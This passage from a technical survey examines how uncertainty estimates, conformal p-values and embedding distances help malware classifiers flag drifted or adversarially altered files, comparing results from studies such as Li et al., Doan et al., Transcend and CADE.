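| 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.265 bits | 0.735 bits |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

When all five models output 0.5, the file may have features that are equally common in benign and malicious software. Entropy flags this file, but mutual information does not. When the models disagree, both measures flag the file. If the file with five outputs of 0.01 is in fact malicious, all the models are wrong and neither measure flags it. How useful these measures are for monitoring depends on how often drift and attacks cause disagreement and how often they cause unanimous errors.

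### Uncertainty on new and drifted files

Models tend to disagree more about files from new malware families. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, examined the 2018 version of the EMBER data, in which 363 of 200,000 test files belong to families absent from the training data. An ensemble of 16 decision-tree classifiers and a neural network with dropout that takes a program's raw bytes both gave high uncertainty to most files from new families and low uncertainty to most files from known ones. A Bayesian version of logistic regression mostly failed to do so, probably because different versions of such a simple model cannot disagree much.

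However, the 363 files make up less than 0.2% of the test set. If a monitor flagged all of them and 1% of the remaining files, they would be outnumbered by about 2,000 other flagged files.

Nguyen and colleagues also used uncertainty to improve the verdicts themselves, at the very low false-positive rates that antivirus products need. In the simplest version they replaced the average prediction p̄ with

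p̄ + α₁ · (mutual information) + α₂ · (average entropy)

and chose the two α values on validation data. They tested this on SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million Windows files from the security company Sophos. With a target of one false positive per 100,000 benign files, an ensemble of five neural networks detected 80.2% of the malware, against an expected 69% for earlier methods. Adding the uncertainty terms raised this only to 80.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from averaging the five networks. The terms were more useful for keeping a weaker ensemble of decision trees to its target. When that ensemble aimed for 0.1% false positives, it produced 0.149% without them and between 0.097% and 0.109% with them.

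Li and colleagues ran a broader test on Android, combining four detectors with six ways of producing probabilities, for 24 combinations in total. DeepDrebin uses Drebin's features. MultimodalNN uses five groups of features, including permissions, text strings and counts of machine instructions. DeepDroid uses the sequence of instructions in an app, and Droidetec uses the sequence of the app's calls to Android functions. The six methods were the unmodified network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, a deep ensemble of ten networks and a weighted version of that ensemble.

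Li and colleagues trained all 24 detectors on the Drebin dataset, and accuracy on held-out files from the same dataset was between 98.15% and 99.44%. They then tested the detectors on 12,383 malicious and 340 benign apps from 2013, taken from the malware repository VirusShare, and accuracy fell to between 52.85% and 82.69%. DeepDrebin's calibration error rose from 0.006 to 0.359, and temperature scaling did not help (0.363) because its constant had been fitted to the Drebin data. Variational inference raised DeepDrebin's accuracy on the VirusShare apps from 63.96% to 82.69%, the highest of any detector, but lowered MultimodalNN's from 69.02% to 58.17%.

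Withholding the predictions with the highest entropy helped somewhat. The unmodified networks gave many files an entropy of zero whether or not the verdict was right, so moving the threshold had little effect on their accuracy. Ensembles gave fewer files zero entropy and made three of the detectors more accurate on the predictions they kept, especially at entropies below 0.3. For DeepDrebin, variational inference and dropout worked better than ensembles.

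To study drift over time, Li and colleagues trained detectors on AndroZoo apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016, using the same 129,728 apps as the original TESSERACT study. Every detector's performance declined. Ensembles helped three of the detectors for several months and then lost their advantage. Accuracy fell steeply as entropy rose, so high entropy was a useful sign of error. But almost every detector gave most apps low entropy, even though many of the verdicts were now wrong. The exceptions were DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN with variational inference. Li and colleagues call variational inference promising but conclude that none of the detectors coped well with change over time.

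Results on packed Windows programs are similar. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, trained on EMBER and tested on a collection of mostly packed files. A conformal method based on the output probability accepted incorrect predictions at a rate of 22.8%. Using the entropy of an ensemble instead cut the rate to 16%. They also tried a "prior network", a single network that imitates an ensemble and needs examples of unfamiliar data during training. They used adversarial examples as the unfamiliar data, and the network handled the shifts less well than the ensemble. Yumlembam and colleagues suspect these examples were the reason, which would fit the finding by Bošanský and colleagues that computed attacks are a poor guide to real change.

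AURORA, the evaluation framework of Herzog and colleagues, is the longest test under drift and covers 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Ten classifiers were first trained on the labelled apps from 2021 and then received 400 new labels a month, mostly for the apps they classified with the least certainty. Herzog and colleagues compared 16 confidence scores over the last 30 months, including plain confidence, distances from the training data and conformal scores.

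The 400 apps ranked most uncertain contained 17.2% to 30.6% of a month's errors, depending on the score, while 400 apps chosen at random would have contained 11.7%. A month with 3,400 apps and a typical error rate of 8.1% would have about 275 errors. Analysts who reviewed 400 apps would find 84 of those errors with the best score and 32 by picking at random. Choosing apps by confidence therefore helps analysts find more errors with the same number of reviews, but most errors still go unreviewed.

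Some classifiers were least reliable where they were most confident. DRMD, which had the highest F1 score, was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions. DeepDrebin's plain confidence ranked errors better than any other score overall, with an error rate of 4.6% in the more confident half of its predictions. But withholding DeepDrebin's uncertain verdicts lowered the F1 score on the remaining predictions by 7.4 points, because many of the withheld verdicts were correct detections of malware. Nine of the 16 scores had this problem.

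The ranking also worsened over time. Herzog and colleagues measured each score's AUROC for telling misclassified apps from correctly classified ones. For DeepDrebin, it fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six, and 13 of the 16 scores showed a downward trend. On an older AndroZoo sample, with only 50 new labels a month, the same measure fell from 0.76 to 0.46 while DeepDrebin's F1 score rose by 1.81 points a month. An operator who followed only the F1 score would have thought the system was improving, even though by the end a wrong prediction was slightly more likely to receive a higher confidence score than a correct one.

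Language models can also form an ensemble. In *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, Karbab (2026) gives five copies of a 27-billion-parameter model the same decompiled code, together with similar functions from known files, and computes the entropy of their votes. The entropy is 0 if the vote is unanimous, 0.72 if it is four to one and 0.97 if it is three to two. It averaged 0.12 to 0.14 for correct verdicts and 0.82 to 0.86 for wrong ones, a much clearer separation than in the Android studies. Sending 4.2% of files to analysts left false-positive and false-negative rates of 1.6% each, and sending 14.8% reduced them to 0.3% and 0.5%. The test files were newer than the reference files, but Karbab gives no monthly figures, so it is unclear whether the separation lasts. Each file took about 42 seconds, compared with less than one second for the two conventional neural networks tested.

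### Uncertainty on adversarial malware

Drift produces some unanimous errors by accident, but an attacker has a reason to produce them deliberately, and the attacks in Li and colleagues' experiments did produce them.

Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot inspect the target but can train a substitute for it with the same kind of features DeepDrebin uses. Two attacks on this substitute each produced 1,100 altered malicious apps, which they gave to all 24 detectors. The table shows the share each detector still caught, with the range across the six methods.

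| Detector | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepDrebin | 96.0–96.6% | 64.6–69.9% | 0% |
| MultimodalNN | 96.8–97.8% | 84.3–89.6% | 0% |
| DeepDroid | 87.3–95.0% | 82.0–92.8% | 84.0–93.6% |
| Droidetec | 98.1–99.2% | 88.8–96.2% | 66.0–80.9% |

All twelve detectors built on DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN missed every app in the stronger attack, with calibration errors between 0.992 and 1.000. Since all the apps were malicious, an error close to 1 means an average predicted probability of malice close to 0. Based on the log-likelihoods Li and colleagues report, ten of the twelve detectors typically assigned a probability of about one in ten billion. The two with temperature scaling averaged 0.8% and 0.2%. Ten networks in an ensemble agreed as closely as ten samples from a single network with dropout.

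The attack affected DeepDroid and Droidetec less because it altered Drebin's features, which neither of them uses. It still had some effect, partly because keeping the altered apps working also changed some of the apps' instructions. These results provide little evidence about attacks that target instruction or call sequences, because Li and colleagues found no effective way to build them.

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They assume that an attacker has to keep the malware working and looks for the smallest change that will change the classifier's verdict. The altered file should therefore land just past the decision boundary, in a region with few training examples, where a Bayesian model is uncertain. "For free" means that the classifier avoids the loss of accuracy that usually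 comes with training on adversarial examples.

Doan and colleagues trained a single network and four kinds of approximation, each with ten sets of weights, on about 152,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They assumed the attacker has full knowledge of the target. One attack produced working apps from more than 4,600 real malware samples, and another altered only the feature vectors. They then measured how well uncertainty separates the altered malware from benign apps. The table gives the AUROC, with its range across three limits on how much the attacker may change.

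| Model | Working apps, entropy | Working apps, mutual information | Feature vectors, entropy | Feature vectors, mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.50–0.70 | – | 0.12–0.14 | – |
| Dropout | 0.71–0.76 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Variational inference | 0.63–0.77 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.17–0.19 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.88–0.94 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.51–0.72 | 0.54–0.75 |
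| SVGD | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing: the benign app looked more uncertain than the altered malware in 87% of pairs, so a monitor based on this score would mostly flag harmless apps. Only SVGD withstood the feature-space attack. Two other feature-space attacks were easier to detect, and SVGD's AUROC was at least 0.96 against both.

On PDF files, SVGD with mutual information reached 0.82 and 0.93, compared with 0.59 and 0.65 for the single network. For Windows, Doan and colleagues used 1,001 working adversarial programs from an earlier study and describe the results as consistent with those on Android.

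These figures compare altered malware only with benign apps, not with unaltered malware. If the models are more uncertain about malware in general, some of the separation is unrelated to the attack. A team that can tolerate only 0.2% false flags also can't tell from an AUROC of 0.97 how many altered files it would catch.

The evidence on drift is much thinner. Doan and colleagues trained models on the Drebin data from 2010 to 2012 and measured their uncertainty on 1,000 malicious apps from 2022 and 2023. In their graph, the newer apps stand out, more clearly with entropy than with mutual information. A ten-year gap is an easy test. AURORA tested confidence scores from one month to the next, and they performed much worse.

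### Why the two studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues recorded whether the verdicts and probabilities were right, while Doan and colleagues recorded whether altered malware ranked above benign apps in uncertainty. A classifier could miss every altered file and still be uncertain enough about them for a monitor to catch them. Such a monitor couldn't help the detectors that Li and colleagues tested, because a probability of one in ten billion leaves practically no uncertainty to measure.

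For the same reason, the choice between entropy and mutual information does not explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues used entropy, and Doan and colleagues favour mutual information. But mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so it too must have been almost zero in the stronger attack. In Doan and colleagues' experiments, switching measures changed SVGD's AUROC by less than two points in every Android test. The difference was larger for variational inference, at up to 18 points, but mostly against attacks that were fairly easy to detect.

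The quality of the posterior approximation explains more. Both studies tested dropout, variational inference and ensembles, and dropout and variational inference failed completely under the strongest attacks in each study. The optimistic conclusion rests mainly on SVGD, which Li and colleagues did not test. Doan and colleagues attribute SVGD's success to the diversity of its networks. They measured how far the individual networks' predictions differed from the average on the altered apps and found the largest differences with SVGD, followed by the ensemble. This makes sense, since ten nearly identical networks will make the same mistake. But the results come from one research group, and ensembles did much worse in Li's experiment than in Doan's.

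The attacks also differed in how far they pushed a file past the decision boundary. Doan and colleagues' hypothesis applies to an attacker who stops as soon as the verdict flips. The working apps in their study fit that description fairly well, since even the single network was at least as uncertain about them as about benign apps. The stronger attack in Li's study continued until the detectors were almost certain that the malware was benign. The feature-space attack in Doan's study had a similar effect on the single network, dropout and variational inference. Knowing less about the target did not make Li's attacker weaker, because the attack's strength depended on where the altered file ended up.

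It is also unclear how directly Doan's attacker targeted the Bayesian models. The researchers made the working altered apps from malware that a base network had detected, and they generated only one set because the process was slow. If they also used the base network to compute the changes, they tested SVGD on files designed to fool another model, despite assuming an attacker with full knowledge.

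Neither study tested an attacker who tries to lower the model's uncertainty as well as change its classification. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small changes to images of handwritten digits can severely distort a Bayesian network's uncertainty. Doan and colleagues claim only that uncertainty makes the classifier harder to attack, not that it is a strong defence on its own.

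The two studies support different methods for a monitor meant to cover both drift and attacks. Variational inference gave the most useful uncertainty estimates on drifted apps in Li's experiments, at least with DeepDrebin, but failed against strong attacks in both studies. SVGD did best against attacks, but its drift results consist of one graph comparing apps ten years apart, and Herzog and colleagues did not include it in their month-to-month tracking.

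## Conformal p-values and rejecting a prediction

A two-class network's probabilities for "benign" and "malicious" must add up to one, so a file that resembles neither class still gets at least 0.5 for one of them, and often much more. Conformal methods instead give each class its own p-value, and these need not add up to one. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, points out that a file unlike anything in the training data can then get a low p-value for both classes.

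The p-values come from conformal prediction, which turns a trained model's output into a set of possible labels. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that its guarantees hold for any model and any data distribution. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, instead used the p-values to decide whether to trust the classifier's prediction, which they called conformal evaluation. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, added a theoretical account and a version that needs less computation, called Transcendent.

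### From a score to a decision

The method starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how much a file differs from a class. Developers can derive one from almost any classifier. In a random forest, it can be the share of decision trees that vote against the class. For Drebin's weighted sum, Barbero and colleagues use the negative of the distance from the decision boundary, so the apps closest to the boundary get the highest scores and count as the least typical of their predicted class.

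A score means little by itself, so the evaluator compares it with the scores of calibration files, whose labels are known. If a class has n calibration files, the new file's p-value for that class is

p = (number of calibration files at least as strange as the new file + 1) / (n + 1)

The added 1 counts the new file itself. Barbero and colleagues leave it out of their formula, which makes little difference when n is large.

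Suppose four of 99 malicious calibration files and 599 of 999 benign ones are at least as strange as the new file. The malicious p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05, and the benign p-value is (599 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.60. The classifier labels the file benign.

Credibility is the p-value of the predicted class, here 0.60. Confidence is one minus the highest p-value of any other class, here 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. (This is not the prediction confidence of the previous section.) Jordaney distinguishes four combinations, shown here for files that the classifier labels benign:

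| Benign p-value | Malicious p-value | Credibility | Confidence | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 | The file fits only the predicted class |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | The file fits both classes |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | The file fits neither class |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.60 | The file fits the other class better |

High confidence alone is no reason to trust a verdict, because confidence is highest in the third row, where the file may belong to a new family.

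The evaluator rejects a prediction if its credibility is below the threshold for the predicted class. Barbero and colleagues try many pairs of thresholds, one for each class, on the calibration files. They keep the pair that gives the highest F1 score on the accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of all predictions on those files. If the benign threshold is 0.10, the evaluator accepts the benign verdict in the example.

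This calculation doesn't use the new file's true label. The file gets a credibility of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.95 whether it is a harmless app or malware that an attacker has altered to have the same features. If it is malware, the evaluator accepts the wrong verdict.

### What the p-value guarantees

The guarantee requires the new file and the calibration files to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. A new malicious file is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 files in the example, so the chance that it is one of the five strangest is 5%. In general, the p-value for a file's true class satisfies

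P(p ≤ t) ≤ t, for every t between 0 and 1.

If no two scores tie, the p-value is equally likely to be any positive multiple of 1/(n + 1) up to 1, as *Transductive Conformal Inference with Adaptive Scores* notes.

An operator could use this to control false flags. If the benign threshold were fixed in advance at 0.002, the evaluator would reject correct verdicts on at most 0.2% of benign files. This threshold requires at least 500 benign calibration files, because the lowest possible p-value with n files is 1/(n + 1). Transcend and Transcendent instead choose thresholds by searching the calibration results, so experiments are needed to measure how many correct verdicts they reject.

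The guarantee does not cover how often a drifted file will get a low p-value, and a credibility of 0.60 does not mean that the verdict has a 60% chance of being right.

Drift breaks exchangeability because the new files come from a changed population, and an attack breaks it because someone chose the file's features with a classifier in mind. A low p-value for every class is evidence of such a break. Barbero and colleagues interpret low credibility as a high probability that exchangeability has failed, but a p-value is not that probability. Up to one in twenty ordinary files will have a p-value of 0.05 or less for their true class, so if drift is rare, most files with low values may be ordinary.

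A high p-value for the benign class does not prove that an attacker's file is benign. The conformal guarantee limits only how often the p-value for a file's true class is low. Benign is the wrong class for disguised malware, and no theorem rules out a high p-value for a wrong class.

### Transcend on newer Android apps

Jordaney's thesis reports the Android experiment in detail. He trained Drebin's classifier on the Drebin dataset, which covers 2010 to 2012, and tested it on 9,000 apps from Marvin, a collection that runs to 2014. Half of the test apps were malicious. The classifier wrongly flagged only two benign apps but missed 2,890 of the 4,500 malicious ones. Transcend then rejected 2,627 of the 9,000 predictions, or 29%.

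| Predictions | Benign apps, right | Benign apps, wrong | Malware, right | Malware, wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 4,498 | 2 | 1,610 | 2,890 | 68% |
| Kept | 4,257 | 2 | 1,610 | 504 | 92% |
| Rejected | 241 | 0 | 0 | 2,386 | 9% |

The evaluator removed 83% of the missed malware and kept every correct detection, but the 504 malicious apps that remained accounted for 11% of the "benign" verdicts it accepted.

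The rejected apps were also useful for retraining. Jordaney added them to the training data with their correct labels and tested the new classifier on another 9,000 Marvin apps. It detected 94% of the malware, up from 36% on the earlier batch, but false positives rose from 2 to 87.

In a second experiment, Jordaney simulated a new malware family by training a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and testing it on an eighth, Tracur. The classifier had to choose one of the seven, and it assigned most of the Tracur files to a family called Vundo. Some of its probabilities were above 0.5, but the p-values for all seven families were close to zero. An analyst could have told from the p-values that the files belonged to none of the known families.

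The Android result probably overstates how well the method detects natural drift. Barbero and colleagues object that combining two datasets created an artificial jump. They measured the difference between training and test malware with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The divergence was 697 for Drebin and Marvin, but averaged 190 between the training and test periods of their own AndroZoo sample.

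### Making the method affordable

Transcend's original method was also too slow for a large dataset. It treats every training file as a calibration file, and to score one fairly it has to train a new classifier on all the others. Barbero and colleagues estimated that their Android experiment would take 1.9 years of processor time this way. They tested three cheaper evaluators:

- **The approximate transductive evaluator** leaves out a tenth of the training files at a time, so it trains ten classifiers for calibration. It assumes that leaving out a batch moves the decision boundary about as little as leaving out one file.
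- **The inductive evaluator** sets aside one calibration set and trains a single classifier on the rest. It is the fastest, but its results depend on a lucky or unlucky split.
- **The cross-conformal evaluator** trains ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set, and keeps them all. It accepts a prediction if more than half of them accept it.

They used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from AndroZoo. They trained and calibrated on the apps from 2014, then tested on each month from 2015 to 2018. The table gives the F1 score averaged over those 48 months (the AUT).

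| Evaluator | Processor time | F1, no rejection | F1, kept | F1, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate transductive | 46.1 hours | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| Inductive | 11.5 hours | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Cross-conformal | 36.6 hours | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |

The first two evaluators in the table kept the F1 score of accepted predictions above 0.8 for two years, which Barbero and colleagues count as twice the classifier's normal life. Adding a threshold on confidence raised the inductive evaluator's average from 0.762 to 0.887 but hardly changed the other two. A random search for thresholds with 10,000 trials did about as well as an exhaustive search with 1.3 million.

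An F1 of zero does not mean that every rejected prediction was wrong, as Barbero and colleagues take it to, because F1 does not count benign files correctly labeled benign. The rejected predictions in Jordaney's experiment also have an F1 of zero, yet 241 of them were right. The Android evaluators rejected an average of 26.45 apps a day, or about 38,600 over four years. The whole dataset has only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were benign. The F1 score does not measure how many of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

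The rejection rate also rose as the classifier aged. It started near the 15% limit and averaged about 20%. Barbero and colleagues consider 26 apps a day manageable, citing an estimate that an average company can label 80. On a stream the size of EMBER2024, 20% would be about 10,000 files a week. When they set the thresholds to reject as little as possible, the rejection rate stayed below 10%, but the evaluator accepted more wrong predictions.

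### Are p-values better than probabilities?

Barbero and colleagues also set thresholds on the classifier's probabilities, using the same data splits. The average F1 on kept predictions was only 0.531, 0.388 and 0.532 for the three evaluators, and on rejected predictions it was between 0.410 and 0.426. The probability thresholds therefore rejected many correct detections.

The p-values' advantage is hard to explain for the inductive evaluator. An app's credibility depends only on its predicted class and its distance from the decision boundary, and credibility never falls as that distance grows. The probability of the predicted class also grows with the distance. Two well-chosen probability thresholds, one per class, could therefore reject almost exactly the same apps. The advantage probably comes from how the search chose the thresholds, or from differences between the classifiers, whose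 F1 before rejection was 0.440 in one run and 0.405 in the other. This reasoning doesn't apply to the cross-conformal evaluator, because its ten classifiers vote, much like an ensemble.

As with temperature scaling, a conversion that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve the ranking. Herzog and colleagues take this point from Rabanser and Papernot. A better nonconformity score can change the order, so the choice of score may matter more for a monitor than the conformal calculation applied to it.

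The results were similar on Windows programs from 2017. In the sixth month of the data, when a large group of drifted malware arrived, Transcendent rejected more files without accepting more errors, while probability thresholds rejected many correct predictions. On PDF files collected over five weeks in 2012, which showed little drift, probability thresholds worked much better but still accepted some errors that Transcendent rejected.

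Ordinary conformal prediction did poorly under drift. Barbero and colleagues tested CP-Reject, which predicts the class with the highest p-value and is designed to limit the average number of errors among the predictions it keeps. On the drifting Android apps, the predictions it kept and the ones it rejected had similar F1 scores. It worked much better on the PDF files, as expected, since its guarantee depends on exchangeability.

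Later work found better detectors for new malware families. In *DREAM*, He, Lei and colleagues (2024) describe a detector that checks whether the classifier gives similar predictions for a file and a reconstruction of it. They report an average AUROC 11.5% higher than Transcendent's. They also object that Transcendent is slow to train and needs reference data from training whenever it evaluates a file, which creates storage and security problems when the detector runs on a customer's own machines.

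### From single files to streams

Network intrusion detectors also face drift, because devices and their traffic change after training. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts Transcendent's evaluators to a neural network that classifies network connections as benign or malicious. FIRCE processes connections in chunks and retrains the classifier when low p-values indicate drift. The chunks shrink when drift is frequent and grow when traffic is stable.

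Barrett and colleagues also introduced a cross-conformal evaluator that needs less computation because it trains one network instead of one per fold. They recorded traffic from ten household devices, including some new attacks for the drift test. In other experiments, they trained on two public datasets and tested on the same drifted traffic.

| Training data | Cross-conformal: F1, run time | Cheaper version: F1, run time | Inductive: F1, run time |
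| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household devices | 0.9998, 785 s | 0.9999, 676 s | 0.9999, 627 s |
| CICIDS2018 | 0.9811, 16,584 s | 0.9816, 6,021 s | 0.9288, 5,628 s |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.9861, 1,793 s | 0.9889, 717 s | 0.9929, 601 s |

The much faster version matched the cross-conformal evaluator, but it loses the statistical guarantee because it calibrates on the same connections that trained the network. A network usually fits its training data better than new data, so new connections will tend to look too strange and get p-values that are too low, even without drift.

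The results also provide little evidence about the value of detecting drift. The inductive evaluator never triggered retraining with the household or UNSW-NB15 data, yet its F1 was at least as high as that of either cross-conformal version. The approximate transductive evaluator recalibrated four times on each and scored only slightly higher, at 1.0000 and 0.9950. Barrett and colleagues give no rejection rates, so the extra work for analysts is unknown. Most of the attacks in their data flood a device with traffic, and the researchers list robustness to adversarial inputs as an open problem.

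A monitor can also use conformal p-values to raise an alarm without rejecting any single file. While the data remain exchangeable, the p-values for true classes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a long run of fairly low values is evidence of change. *WATCH* (2025) accumulates this evidence in running totals called martingales and raises an alarm when a total passes a threshold. One total uses only the features and detects covariate shift. The main total also uses labels and can adapt to mild covariate shift. If the main total triggers an alarm while the features appear unchanged, the likely cause is concept drift in the strict sense. Malware labels rarely arrive early enough to make this diagnosis in time.

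### Malware in disguise

Jordaney notes that malware authors often design their files to be indistinguishable from benign ones, and that such files tend to get high p-values for the wrong class. He uses this to argue against martingale methods, which consider only the p-values for true labels. But it is also a problem for Transcend, which accepts a benign verdict when the benign p-value is high.

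When scores come from the classifier's own output, a stronger attack can even raise credibility. The farther an altered app lies on the benign side of Drebin's decision boundary, the less strange it looks as a benign app. Under the stronger attack in Li and colleagues' study, the affected networks classified altered malware as benign with almost complete confidence, so p-values computed from their output would probably make the files look like typical benign apps. The Drebin, Marvin and AndroZoo experiments don't show how often this happens, because they measured drift and not computed attacks.

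A different nonconformity score might help. Papernot and McDaniel combine conformal prediction with a comparison of an input and its nearest neighbours in the training data, to find predictions that may come from adversarial inputs. Barbero and colleagues, who cite this method, note that it applies only to neural networks that classify images. With such a score, a disguised file would still look ordinary if its nearest neighbours were benign.

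A conformal method can keep its guarantee under attack if no change permitted to the attacker can move a file's nonconformity score for the malicious class by more than a known amount, δ. The defender subtracts δ from the score before computing the malicious p-value. The resulting p-value is at least as high as that of the unaltered malware, so the guarantee for the original file also holds for the altered one.

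In the running example, the malicious p-value was 0.05. If subtracting δ means that 23 calibration files instead of 4 are at least as strange as the file being tested, the p-value rises to 24 / 100 = 0.24. A conformal predictor that keeps every label with a p-value above 0.10 would return only "benign" before the correction but both labels after it, so the file would go to an analyst. With this threshold, the corrected predictor would keep the label "malicious" for at least 90% of malware, altered or not.

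This correction leaves more files undecided, because the defender has to apply it to harmless apps too. A larger δ protects against stronger attacks but sends more benign files to review.

A value for δ is also hard to justify. For Drebin's weighted sum, changing k features moves the score by at most k times the largest absolute weight. But a malware author can change many features as long as the program still works, so any choice of k is a guess about the attacker. The guarantee also requires the malware to have been exchangeable with the calibration malware before the attacker altered it. Drift breaks that condition, which makes a correction for attacks unreliable.

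## Distance from the training data

Prediction confidence, ensembles and most conformal scores depend on the classifier's own output, so they can fail when the classifier is confidently wrong. A monitor can instead measure how far a file is from the training data.

The difficulty is choosing how to measure distance. Counting the features that differ between two apps gives every feature equal weight. Two versions of one malicious app might differ in 50 features because the developer renamed components and changed network addresses, while a malicious messaging app and a harmless one might differ in only five. Researchers therefore train a neural network to turn each file into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure distances between embeddings.

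Contrastive learning trains the network on pairs of files, pulling similar files together and pushing dissimilar ones apart. Researchers can create similar pairs of images without labels, for instance by cropping one photograph in two ways. Malware has no obvious equivalent, so the pairs usually come from family labels, and errors in those labels distort the distances. For example, the 2018 EMBER data contain 8,417 files in a "family" called "high", a name taken by mistake from the antivirus verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)".

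### How CADE scores a file

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, found this labelling error while looking for data to test their own contrastive detector. The group overlaps with the one that built BODMAS. Their network is an autoencoder, which has two parts. For Android apps, the encoder compresses 1,340 features into seven numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the features from those seven. Training minimises

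average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · average of [(1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)²].

The first average is over files and compares each feature vector x with its rebuilt version x̂. The second is over pairs of files, where d is the distance between their embeddings, and y is 0 if they share a class and 1 otherwise. Pairs from the same class add d², so training pulls their embeddings together. Pairs from different classes add a penalty only while their embeddings are closer than a margin m, which was 10 in the main experiments. The constant λ, set to 0.1, weights the second average.

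After training, CADE scores a new file in five steps:

1. Average the embeddings of the training files in each class i to find the class's centroid.
2. Measure each training file's distance from its centroid, and take the median of these distances, d̃_i.
3. Measure how much the distances typically vary: MAD_i = 1.4826 · median(|d − d̃_i|), over the training files in the class. The constant makes this match the standard deviation when the distances follow a bell curve.
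4. Measure the new file's distance d_i from each centroid and compute A_i = |d_i − d̃_i| / MAD_i.
5. Take the smallest A_i, and flag the file if it is above 3.5.

A file therefore gets a flag only if it is an outlier for every known class. An invented example with two families shows the effect of dividing by the typical spread:

| | Family A | Family B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances of five training files from the centroid | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.5 |
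| Median distance | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Median deviation from that distance | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| MAD | 0.445 | 1.483 |
| Distance of the new file | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Score of the new file | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The smaller score is 2.7, so CADE does not flag the file. The file is nearer to family A, but family B is so scattered that a distance of 7 is not extreme for it. If the file were at a distance of 9 from family B, the second score would be 4.0 and CADE would flag the file.

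Yang and colleagues measure distance from the centroid because a single odd training file could make everything near it look familiar. As a side effect of the absolute value in step 4, a file unusually close to a centroid also scores as unusual.

CADE then ranks the flagged files for analysts by their unadjusted distance from the nearest centroid, so the spread of a class affects which files are flagged but not their order. CADE can also list the features that put a file far from its nearest class.

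### Results on unseen families

For the main Android test, Yang and colleagues took 3,317 malicious apps from eight Drebin families. They left each family out of the training data in turn and measured how well CADE picked out its members among newer apps from the other seven. These are the averages:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Transcend | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
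| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The ordinary autoencoder had the same layers as CADE but no contrastive term. It found no new-family apps at CADE's threshold of 3.5, so Yang and colleagues had to lower the threshold to zero and rely on the ranking. Transcend used the classifier's output probability as its nonconformity score, so its result is better evidence about that score than about conformal evaluation in general.

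For a larger test, Yang and colleagues used Windows malware from the company Blue Hexagon. They trained CADE on the 5, 10 or 15 largest families and tested it on the following month's files, which included at least 155 new families. F1 fell from 0.97 with five known families to 0.95 with ten and 0.87 with 15. It fell because some new variants of the known families lay even farther from the training data than the unseen families did, not because new families had become harder to separate from known ones. They counted flags on such variants as false positives, although an operator looking for any kind of drift would want to see them.

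These malware tests contained no benign files. CADE had to recognise new families among files already known to be malicious, whereas most files a deployed detector receives are benign.

Yang and colleagues did run a small test with benign apps, using the same two collections as Jordaney and colleagues, Drebin and Marvin. A classifier trained on Drebin had an F1 of 0.70 on apps from Marvin, half of which were malicious. Adding 150 Marvin apps chosen by CADE to the training data raised the F1 to 0.92, while adding 150 chosen by Transcend raised it to 0.76. Barbero and colleagues' objection to the artificial jump between these collections applies here too.

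He and colleagues report that, on new malware families, DREAM's average AUROC was 12.0% higher than CADE's. Its lead over Transcendent was about the same, so CADE and Transcendent performed about equally well. CADE's large lead over conformal evaluation elsewhere may therefore depend on the data, the classifier and the nonconformity score.

### Density and Mahalanobis distance

Researchers working on images had already used distances to look for adversarial examples. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated how many training images of the predicted class lie near a new image. They took the embedding φ(x) from the classifier's last hidden layer and computed

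K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²), over training images x_i of the predicted class.

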